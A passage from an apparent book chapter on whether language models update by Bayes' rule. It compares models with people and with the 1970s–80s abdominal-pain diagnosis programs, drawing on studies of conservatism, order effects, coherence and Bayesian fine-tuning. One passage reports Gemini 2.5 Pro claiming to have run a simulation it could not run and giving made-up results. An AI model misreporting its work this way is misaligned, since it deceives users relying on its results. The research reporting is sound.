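These lasting errors are systematic, like people's, but not always in the same direction. People who see a lot of evidence are usually underconfident, while the standard variational method is overconfident. A chain stuck at disease A gives the same answer as a doctor who never thought of disease B. Amortised inference resembles the learned mapping that Dasgupta and colleagues think people use, so it should fail in similar ways.

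Systematic errors are easier to find in a program than in a person. A tester can draw thousands of true answers from the prior, simulate evidence for each and count how often the program's 95% intervals contain the truth. In the example of the two rowers, they would contain it about 61% of the time. That rate would stay the same throughout the test, whereas a person would tire or learn. But the result is an average over simulated cases, so a program could pass and still be wrong about an unusual patient. The test also assumes the model is correct, so it can't detect a wrong base rate.

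Repeatability is a drawback when many people rely on one program. People differ in how far they neglect base rates, so a second doctor may catch the first one's mistake, whereas rerunning the same variational program will repeat any mistake it made. A different method would provide a better check. Running MCMC on a few hundred of the cases that a faster program has already handled, for instance, could reveal disagreements.

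## Do today's language models update by Bayes' rule?

Müller and colleagues trained their networks on problems drawn from a known prior. A language model instead learns mainly from text that people wrote, which includes both good and bad reasoning, so only tests can show whether it updates correctly. Models that answer immediately usually update badly, but some recent models come close to the correct posterior if they first work through the problem in writing, at least when the problem states every number they need.

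### Reading a model's beliefs

Researchers can ask a language model for a numerical probability, or they can look at the probabilities it uses to choose its words. Before writing each token (a word or part of one), the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the text ends with "My favourite author is", the probability of "Jane Austen" can stand in for a belief about the speaker.

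Both measures have faults. A stated number may not match whatever guides the model's later choices, and a token probability depends on what the question asks for. Suppose the evidence supports a 75% chance that a coin lands heads, and a researcher asks the model to predict the next toss. The model could put 99% of its probability on the word "heads" without being overconfident about the coin, because heads is the best guess. Some researchers therefore train a small program, called a probe, to recover a belief from the numbers inside the network as it reads the text. But a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

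Whichever measure they choose, researchers can compare the result with one of two standards. If the problem specifies the prior and the likelihoods, as Edwards's bags of chips do, they can calculate the correct posterior and compare the model's answer with it. Otherwise they can ask the model for its own prior, likelihoods and posterior, and check whether these are consistent with Bayes' rule. This second test works even for questions with no agreed answer, such as who someone's favourite author is. However, a model can pass it with absurd probabilities, just as a doctor can update correctly from a wrong base rate.

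Early results were discouraging. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that models' probabilities for simple pairs of events were often incoherent. The same year, Fabian Falck and colleagues reported that the order of interchangeable observations affected models' predictions, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). Falck's team also tested a subtler requirement. If a model gives heads a 70% chance, makes up the next toss, adds it to the text and predicts again, its prediction shouldn't move on average, because the invented toss gives no new information about the coin. A rise to 73% after heads, for example, has to be balanced by a fall to 63% after tails. The predictions drifted instead, and Falck's team concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general, according to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

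### Answering at once

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) applied the self-consistency test to models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. In one item, about a speaker's favourite novelist, the evidence was the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured how much this sentence changed the model's odds of "Jane Austen" against "William Shakespeare". They also measured how many times more probable the sentence was after a text naming Austen than after one naming Shakespeare. This is the model's own likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule the odds should change by exactly that factor.

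Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the actual and the correct changes (in logarithms) rose with model size, from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. But correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. In ten models for which the paper gives figures, the typical update was only 30% to 48% of the size that the model's own likelihoods implied. This fraction is b in the equation that describes both human errors, and it is similar to the averages Benjamin found for people.

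The models' conservatism may be partly an artefact of the test sentences. Imran and colleagues found that updates fell further short of Bayes' rule when the model assigned the evidence sentence a low probability, and many of their sentences had low probabilities. None of the models had more than about 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), inspired by Edwards's chip experiments, tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, a model saw 100 tosses of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicted the next toss after each. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of heads after 15 heads in 20 tosses is 16/22, or 73%. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues (2025) had found that models come close to the exact answer once they have seen enough tosses.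 In the *BayesBench* test, the small models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Some of this overshooting may come from how the predictions were measured, since the researchers asked for a prediction and read the probability the model gave each possible answer.

In another test, the prompt described four types of film viewer by the average rating each type gives to every film. The model then saw 50 ratings from a new viewer, with the films' titles hidden, and had to identify the viewer's type and predict a rating for one more film. The table gives the average distance between the model's answer and the exact Bayesian answer, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make the two agree.

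| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 61% | 28% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62% | 40% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47% | 66% |

The largest models were better at identifying the type, but their probabilities for the rating were further from the correct ones. Comparing the models with the exact calculation is somewhat unfair, because the calculation used each type's full spread of ratings while the models were given only averages. But that can't explain why the largest models did worse on ratings than the smallest, since all of them were given the same averages. The largest models may have put most of their probability on a single best guess.

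Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap in medical triage. The larger models could identify whether a simulated patient was exaggerating or playing down the symptoms, and the best of them gave the right answer a probability of about 80%. But they didn't reliably use this information when assessing how urgent the case was. Even with patients who reported accurately, the seven models classed between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies.

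### Long conversations and the order of evidence

Evidence in a conversation arrives piece by piece, between the model's own replies. Samanta and colleagues tested whether this matters, using 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model either read the facts in order or learned them in conversation with a second model playing the poster. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they learned the facts in conversation. This is a bias, because a model's own sympathetic replies are not evidence about who was at fault. The largest models corrected much of it as more facts came out. However, the simulated poster reworded the facts, so the evidence was not exactly the same in both versions.

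Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order more directly in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They took transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, divided each into pieces of evidence and had a language model act as the court. The model received the evidence in three rounds, either starting or ending with the items most favourable to the prosecution. The six models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. All six convicted more often when the prosecution's best evidence came first, even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule.

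Not all of that difference is an error, because after one round a model that has seen the strongest third of the evidence should convict more often than one that has seen the weakest third. When the researchers told GPT-5 to follow Bayes' rule, its first-round conviction rate was 87% after the strongest third and 22% after the weakest. Only the verdicts after the last round, when the model has seen all the evidence in either order, show whether order itself matters. A verdict is also a cruder measure than a probability, because a tiny change in probability near the threshold can turn an acquittal into a conviction. Cheng and colleagues describe the models as only partly insensitive to order, and suggest that the models discount later evidence when it conflicts with a conclusion they have already reached.

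The trials lasted only three rounds. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied longer interactions, in which a model repeatedly played a simple game against one of two types of opponent. Suppose one type chooses move A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Each A should then double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. The researchers used probes to read the beliefs of three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) and measured the models' updates in the same way as Imran and colleagues.

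In the early rounds, Llama's internal belief moved by about the right amount, but later it moved too little. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in a poker game and a bluffing game. The beliefs that the models stated in words followed Bayes' rule less closely from the start, and they also got worse over time.

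Llama's memory may be part of the reason. The opponent's first move and most recent moves were the easiest to recover by probing Llama's internal state, and those in the middle were the hardest. The resulting bias would differ from the steady discounting of old evidence that Benjamin found in people, because the first move would keep its influence.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best reply to the belief that the probe recovered. Judging these models only by their moves would therefore underestimate how much they had inferred about their opponents.

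### Did the models condemn their own reasoning?

Language models can update differently when the answer is socially awkward. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet problems that Jack Cao and colleagues had used with people in 2019. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models typically gave the man about a 70% chance of being the doctor. When told that one of the two had recently performed surgery, they raised that person's chance of being the doctor to nearly 100%.

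In a later experiment, the models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. Claude's median rating was 1 on all four and GPT-4o's was 2, while people's medians were 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used base rates themselves.

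But the models' low ratings for accuracy were consistent with their own beliefs about nurses. When Vitali and Banaji asked what percentage of nurses perform surgery, the models answered 0% in at least 99% of trials. If that is right, anyone who performs surgery is certainly not a nurse, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. Person X could be right only if some nurses did perform surgery. For instance, someone who thinks doctors are 15 times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, and who starts with a 60% probability that the man is a doctor and a 40% probability that the woman is, should end at 96% and 91%. The models' beliefs about nurses don't explain, however, why Claude always gave the lowest possible rating for fairness.

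Claude violated Bayes' rule more clearly in the same experiments. When the researchers asked about nurses and surgery first, Claude always put the chance that the surgeon was the doctor at 100%, as Bayes' rule requires given its 0% figure. When they asked about nurses and surgery last, its median answer was 95%. Both models are well behind current ones.

### Adding reasoning and code

Filbry and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, distinguished how good a model is from how much work it can do before it answers. Earlier studies had often mixed the two together. They tested several models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and tested one with a tool for running code.

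The main test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins that no model could have read about. Each world has eight types of protein, which differ in eight hidden properties, and six experiments that measure those properties. The prompt gives a prior for the eight types and the exact probability distributions for everything else. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result, states a new probability for each type and repeats this up to six times. An exact Bayesian program does the same task for comparison.

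A smaller example with four proteins shows what the task involves. All four are equally likely at first. An experiment then measures one property and gives a value of −1.47. For Xylocorein, that property follows a bell curve with a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, while for Nebulase the mean is 0.94 and the variance 0.81. The other two proteins almost never give such a low value. The likelihood is the height of each curve at −1.47, which is 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.012 for Nebulase. Their ratio is about 29, so the probability of Xylocorein should be 97%.

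Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google released in 2026, picked the right protein but gave it a probability of 64% instead of 97%. It correctly ruled out two others but gave Nebulase 36% instead of 3%. Most people's estimates are too low in much the same way with Edwards's bags, where the correct answer is also 97%. When Gemma could reason first, it calculated each likelihood step by step and gave exactly the right answer.

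The full experiments showed the same pattern. Five models of about 14 to 35 billion parameters played without reasoning: Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4. By the end, each gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the exact program did, because it updated badly and therefore chose experiments badly. The weaker models did little better than random guessing. With reasoning, the three newer models came very close to the correct posterior however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact program. The remaining errors occurred when a model slipped in its arithmetic or reached its token limit before finishing. The models also used thousands of tokens to recheck answers that were already right, which would take a lot of computation in a system that has to update often.

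In a second test, the models played Twenty Questions, trying to identify one of 40 animals. The correct probabilities for this game are unknown, so Filbry and colleagues checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They asked the model how well each animal fitted all the answers so far, and compared the result with what its judgments about the individual questions implied. Without reasoning, every model again finished at least 30 points behind an exact Bayesian player, and the weakest almost never found the animal. Reasoning helped all three newer models, though less than in ProteinWorld. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

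Reasoning was not enough for a harder version of ProteinWorld, in which the hidden properties depend on one another in curved, irregular ways. The likelihoods then have no exact formula, and a program has to estimate them by simulation. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The table shows its answers to a small example after two experiments. (The reference figures also come from simulation.)

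| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set the problem up correctly and recognized that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it claimed to have done so and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from typical values of the hidden properties and ruled out two proteins that had a combined probability of 42%. That mistake would be permanent in a longer investigation, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Gemma, given the same kind of problem, went straight to a rough calculation without inventing a simulation.

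Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a short program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers came within two points of the reference. Over the full set of games, it matched the Bayesian program. This resembles Tenenbaum's proposal that a language model write the probabilistic model and a separate program do the updating. But the prompt supplied every prior and likelihood, so Gemini only had to translate them into code. The experiment doesn't show that it could come up with good priors and likelihoods for a patient or a war. The result also comes from only one language model.

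The findings bear on Edwards's idea of letting people judge the evidence while a computer combines it. A recent system called BED-LLM gives the language model the role Edwards gave to people. In Twenty Questions, the model suggests possible animals and questions, and judges how likely a given animal is to get a yes to a given question. Ordinary software then combines these judgments into probabilities and works out how informative each question would be. Its designers found that this worked better than leaving everything to the models of the time. When Filbry and colleagues repeated the comparison with three newer reasoning models, the models played this game as well without the separate software, and sometimes better.

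### One model, several answers

All those tests took place within a single conversation. Filbry and colleagues also asked models about future events in separate conversations, using 30 sets of related questions. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election, and in another it gave a non-Democrat a 55% chance. It also put the chance of Nvidia's share price closing below $150 in 2026 at 80% and the chance of it closing below $140 at 90%, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. A bookmaker could build a Dutch book from either pair of answers. The researchers found such contradictions in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and type of question.

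When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, the contradictions mostly disappeared. Gemini's answers contradicted each other in 10% of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B's in one set out of 30. A model with its previous answer in context can make the next one consistent with it. This shows that the model can apply the rules of probability, but not that it has stable probability estimates.

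The figures for separate conversations probably overstate how inconsistent the models are. The researchers counted any mismatch, however small, and the models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Two questions that were supposed to have the same answer asked whether courts would "block" some postal voting restrictions and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Random variation and loose wording can hardly explain why Gemini gave a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan a 35% chance and its absence 88%. Filbry and colleagues recommend that someone who uses a model over many sessions keep a written record of its current probabilities and give it back to the model each time.

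Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one conversation, with its earlier answers in view. As in Falck's test, those answers contain no new evidence, so the average probability of each option should stay constant. Instead, it drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independent answers from the same model into the prompt at the start removed most of the drift, and further training reduced it without making the answers less accurate.

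A model's average belief can stay stable even when its beliefs are incoherent. Suppose a model first gives two options 50% each, then always picks the one it didn't pick last time. The average would stay at 50%, but every answer would predictably reverse the model's belief.

### Teaching a model to update

If a model updates badly, its developers can train it on examples of good updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a task in which the model acts as a travel agent. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and learns which the customer preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The customer never explains what they care about, so the model has to infer it from their choices. After each round, the researchers tested the model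 on 100 new sets of three flights.

There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program can update over all of them exactly. It starts by treating them as equally likely and uses each choice to rule out those that don't fit. The researchers compared this program with people and with eight language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini. They then trained copies of three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Some copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and others learned from the program's recommendations, including its mistakes.

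| Who recommends | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact assistant | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Eight models without extra training | 36% to 45% | 37% to 58% |
| Three small models trained on right answers | 43% to 50% | 53% to 62% |
| The same three trained on the exact assistant's guesses | 55% to 57% | 68% to 76% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so several of the untrained models learned almost nothing from the customer's choices. Instructing them to reason step by step didn't help much, nor did giving them 30 rounds instead of five. This seems to conflict with the large benefit that Filbry and colleagues found from reasoning. However, the flight study used older models that lacked the training behind current reasoning modes. Its task was also harder to set up as a calculation, because the prompt didn't state a prior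 or any likelihoods.

Training on the exact Bayesian assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, worked better than training on the right answers. In the first round, nobody can know which flight a new customer will choose, so predicting the right answer is partly luck. The assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far, which the model also has, so copying it teaches the model how to use that evidence. The training also improved recommendations for hotels and for products in an online shop, where writing an exact Bayesian program would be much harder.

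Cheng and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and gets a higher reward the closer its stated probability is to the correct one. They wanted models that could imitate various kinds of juror, so they calculated the correct answer sometimes with Bayes' rule and sometimes with a deliberately biased version of it. Llama 3.1 8B's average error on new settings of these rules fell from 24 percentage points to 17 or 18.

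Good recommendations don't prove that a model has learned to update, since it might have found a shortcut that works for flights. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the trained travel agents, concentrating on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024. The version trained on the exact assistant's guesses agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds didn't significantly change the first version's accuracy, and Bayes' rule requires that their order not matter. When that version disagreed with the exact assistant, it tended to prefer the assistant's second choice to the assistant's third.

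Probes could recover beliefs about the customer from the middle layers of both trained versions, and more accurately from the version trained on the exact assistant's guesses. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models used these beliefs by changing them. They averaged a model's internal activity over 500 cases with the same strong preference, such as one for cheap flights, and blended the result into its activity on a new case. If the recommendation depends on the belief, it should change exactly when the new belief implies a different flight. This prediction held 77% of the time for the version trained on the assistant's guesses and 52% for the version trained on right answers, where chance is 50%.

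The researchers also put the recovered beliefs into the exact assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the version trained on the exact assistant's guesses, this raised agreement with that assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the version was already using nearly all the information in its beliefs. For the version trained on right answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its beliefs contained useful information that it was not using.

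Most of the remaining gap between the better-trained model and exact updating therefore comes from errors in the model's beliefs. Those beliefs were also hard to locate inside the model. Changing the activity at a single point had no effect, and the researchers had to alter eight layers across 33 tokens to change a recommendation. Gemma had learned to approximate Bayes' rule for this task, but without relying on a single component that a developer could inspect and certify, as they could with an inference engine.

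## Do machines update better than people on the same problems?

A machine's answers can differ from the exact posterior and still be better than a person's. To compare the two, researchers have to give both the same problems. Surgeons in Leeds did this in 1971 with a program that applied Bayes' rule to patients' symptoms, and several teams have recently done it with language models.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

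A patient who comes to hospital with sudden abdominal pain may need an operation within hours or no treatment at all. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues chose this problem because it is common, a short list of diagnoses covers almost every case, and surgery usually reveals the correct diagnosis. Their program compared seven diagnoses, including "non-specific pain", which meant that doctors found no cause that needed surgery. It multiplied the prior for each diagnosis by the likelihoods of the patient's symptoms and signs, treating these as independent within each diagnosis. The method was close to Edwards's, but the likelihoods came from records of earlier patients instead of expert judgment.

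Over 11 months the team entered the findings that a registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) had recorded just after examining each of 304 patients. The doctors in charge did not see the program's answers.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| The most senior doctor to see each patient | 79.6% |
| The program | 91.8% |

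The comparison with registrars is the fairest, because they had the same findings as the program. The senior doctors often arrived hours later, when the signs had become clearer, and still did worse than the program. The program correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, compared with 75 for the senior doctors, and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27.

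The program misdiagnosed 25 patients. Eight of them had a condition that was not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so it could not have diagnosed them correctly. The senior doctors identified only one of the eight. For two others, the doctors couldn't agree on what the findings were, so the team had nothing to enter. The trial counted only the diagnosis the program rated most probable, so it doesn't show whether the program's probabilities were well calibrated.

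### The same program in other hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the system in eight centres with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. With the system in place, the first doctor to see a patient diagnosed correctly 65.3% of the time, up from 45.6%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

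The program itself was right in 68.2% of the cases in which doctors used it, far below the 91.8% in Leeds and not much better than the doctors. Part of the doctors' improvement came not from Bayes' rule but from a printed form supplied with the system, which listed what to ask and look for. In four of the centres, the researchers gave some doctors only the form, and those doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors with both the form and the computer reached 64.8%, so the form accounted for more than half of the improvement.

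In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) reported worse results from 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program diagnosed 48% to 59% of cases correctly, an amended version 56% to 62%, and the doctors 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

The formula was the same everywhere, so the drop in accuracy must have come from its inputs. Adams and colleagues point out that registrars examined the patients in the Leeds trial, while more junior doctors examined those in theirs. Doctors in different places also meant different things by the same terms. Suppose doctors at one hospital record "guarding" (tensed abdominal muscles) in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of other patients, a likelihood ratio of 7. If doctors elsewhere use the word more loosely and record it in 80% and 40%, the ratio is only 2. A program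 using the first hospital's figures would still multiply the odds of appendicitis by 7, overestimating them despite correct arithmetic.

By the end of the 1980s few hospitals used such programs. In a review published the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton attributed much of the benefit to the forms, and some to telling doctors how often they had been right, and recommended developing the forms and feedback instead. Of the 76 users who answered a survey by Adams and colleagues, 30% complained that the system took too much time when they were busy. Only 5% disapproved of it on principle, and 94% thought it should be more widely available, so hostility to computers probably wasn't the main reason so few hospitals used it. Attempts to extend the program to other kinds of illness also failed.

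### GPT-4 and the practitioners

A language model can read ordinary case notes and doesn't need a fixed list of diseases. In 2023 Adam Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the four cases and one hypothetical problem that Morgan's team had given to American practitioners. GPT-4 estimated the probability of disease before the test and after each possible result. Before the test and after a negative result, its errors were smaller than the practitioners' in all five problems. After a positive result, it was more accurate in two, about as accurate in two and less accurate in the urine culture case.

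The practitioners had overestimated by so much that it was easy to do better. GPT-4's smaller errors also don't show that it was better at updating, because a more accurate base rate usually leads to a more accurate posterior, even when the response to the test result is the same. The correct answers came from published research, some of which was probably in GPT-4's training data.

### Do the probabilities add up?

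Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, a team led by the psychologist Jiaqi Huang asked Americans to judge how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. In November 2025, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 for *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026). They ran the model once for each of 553 participants, telling it that person's age, gender, education and home state. They told it to give its first impressions and answer as if the result were still unknown. To imitate human memory, they let it see only its seven most recent answers.

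To be coherent, the probabilities of an event and its opposite, such as Trump winning Ohio and Biden winning it, must add up to 100%, a requirement called complementarity. People's totals were off by an average of 25 percentage points, and GPT-5's by 0.004. The same requirement applies to the four possible combinations of winners in two states, where people's totals were off by an average of 125 points and GPT-5's by 0.1. People's four answers therefore typically added up to more than 200%. A pull towards 50% can't fully explain this, because four answers of 50% add up to only 200%.

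The other tests concerned "and" and "or". Suppose someone gives Biden a 40% chance of winning Ohio and a 60% chance of winning Michigan. The chance that he wins both can't be above 40%. An answer of 50% is a single conjunction fallacy, because it is higher than one of the two probabilities, and an answer of 70% is a double fallacy, because it is higher than both. The chance that he wins Ohio or Michigan can't be below 60%. An answer of 50% is a single disjunction fallacy, because it is lower than one of the two probabilities, and an answer of 30% is a double fallacy, because it is lower than both.

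| Error, as a share of judgments | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single conjunction fallacy | 37% | 19% |
| Double conjunction fallacy | 22% | 0.1% |
| Single disjunction fallacy | 35% | 19% |
| Double disjunction fallacy | 23% | 0.1% |

GPT-5 was therefore much more coherent, though it still broke a basic rule in almost a fifth of these judgments. Information about who had won doesn't seem to explain its advantage. On average, it gave Trump a higher probability than Biden of winning Georgia, which Biden won. It made even fewer errors when Imannezhad and colleagues changed the questions to ask about unnamed candidates in the 2028 election.

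Seeing its own recent answers may have helped more. GPT-5 answered the single-state questions first, and there were only six, so it could still see its answer for Trump in Ohio when it reached the question about Biden and could subtract that answer from 100. Filbry and colleagues found that Gemini often contradicted itself in separate conversations but seldom within one. When GPT-5 judged pairs of states, its single-state answers were often no longer visible, which could be why it made more errors on the pairs. The researchers didn't vary the number of visible answers, so they couldn't test this. But people also answered the single-state questions together, and many still gave answers that didn't add up to 100.

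Across runs, GPT-5's rates of conjunction and disjunction fallacies correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that one mechanism causes both kinds of error in GPT-5, as in a psychological model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. Each run asked about one of two sets of three states, and the choice of set strongly affected both error rates, while the personal details had little effect on either. A simpler explanation may be that one set produced more errors of both kinds, which would make the two rates rise and fall together.

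None of this tests updating directly. Some of the 78 questions asked for conditional probabilities, such as Biden's chance of winning Michigan if Trump wins Missouri. The answers to those questions, combined with the other answers, could show whether people or GPT-5 came closer to Bayes' rule, but the published comparison doesn't use them.

### Choosing what to look at

In most of these tasks someone else chooses the evidence, but in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had the players choose it themselves. Each game has four buttons, and pressing one shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets 2 to 15 presses and then must name the biased button. In each round some buttons may be unavailable.

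Each of the four buttons starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. A red from button A is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if A is biased as if it isn't, so it raises A's probability to 37.5%. A green is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times as likely, so it lowers A's probability from 25% to about 6% and outweighs two reds.

The researchers calculated that the best possible strategy wins 67.8% of games, then split each player's shortfall into two parts. To measure the loss from choosing presses badly, they kept the player's presses but used Bayes' rule to name the button, and compared the result with the best strategy. The rest of the shortfall came from drawing the wrong conclusion from those presses. The table gives both losses in percentage points for 46 people, who played 100 games each, and for some of the models.

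| Player | Lost in choosing buttons | Lost in drawing the conclusion | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini, little reasoning | 7.9 | 11.4 | 49% |
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5, little reasoning | 7.3 | 15.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, little reasoning | 7.4 | 22.8 | 38% |
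| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 4.6 | 2.2 | 61% |

With extended reasoning, the models won about as often as people. Six of the eight drew significantly better conclusions than people, and the other two did about as well. But every model chose its evidence less well than people, and the difference was significant for all but Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Many of the models that had to answer without reasoning did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, including Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

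In one 15-round game, a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b named the correct button only with extended reasoning. Button A had shown three reds and one green, C had shown five reds and two greens, and B and D had each shown one red and one green. The correct posterior is 44% for A and 29% for C, because C's second green counts heavily against it. With little reasoning, the model named C after noting that it had started with two reds. When it reasoned at length, it listed every press, calculated that A had shown red 75% of the time and C 71%, and named A.

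Comparing percentages gave the right answer here, but it isn't the same as applying Bayes' rule. A button that gives one red in one press has a higher percentage of reds than a button that gives nine in ten, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.8, compared with about 40. People also relied on proportions when Kahneman and Tversky showed them samples from two decks of cards.

The models chose evidence poorly despite reasoning at length about it. In its extended mode, gpt-oss-20b wrote 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press, compared with only 2,000 to 5,000 before naming a button. The result also doesn't prove that people are generally good at choosing evidence, because the best strategy in this game is always to press the available button that currently seems most likely to be biased. Someone who habitually checks their favourite theory would do that anyway, and in other games the habit could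 lead to worse choices. Guiomar and colleagues tested only one set of probabilities and acknowledge that others might call for different strategies. The models' weakness may not be general either, since a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, chose its own experiments in Filbry and colleagues' protein game and identified proteins as well as the exact program did.

### Judgments without a correct answer

In much everyday reasoning, people have no numbers to work from. For example, they might judge how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual, given that there was an accident on the highway. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 210 inferences like this one in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each one 30 times.

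People and models mostly agreed about what was very likely or very unlikely. They differed on the cases in between, where people's typical ratings were near the middle of the scale and the models' seldom were. The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. Raising the randomness setting didn't produce as much variety as people showed, and some models began to write strings of random words before reaching that level. Asking a model to play different people or having it reason more had little effect.

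The models' shortage of middling answers may be a sign of overconfidence, as Kamath and colleagues conclude, but their data can't establish this because nobody knows how often traffic gets worse after some unspecified accident on some unspecified road. If it gets worse 95% of the time, a model that answers 95 is more accurate than a person who answers 70. Some people may also have answered near the middle because they were unsure about the question, as Enke and Graeber found with bags of coloured balls.

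The models' less varied answers are even weaker evidence of a fault. Thirty people have different histories and so different priors, whereas thirty runs of one model all start from the same training. An exact Bayesian program would give the same answer every time. Less variety does matter when a model stands in for a group of people, and these results are most directly relevant to that use.

### How fair are the comparisons?

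Machines most clearly outperform people at combining evidence that someone has already recorded in a usable form. Their advantage shrinks when the reasoner has to work out what the evidence means. In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, which stated no likelihoods, people did about as well as language models that had no extra training. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly did far better than either, but its designers had given it a list of the possible preferences.

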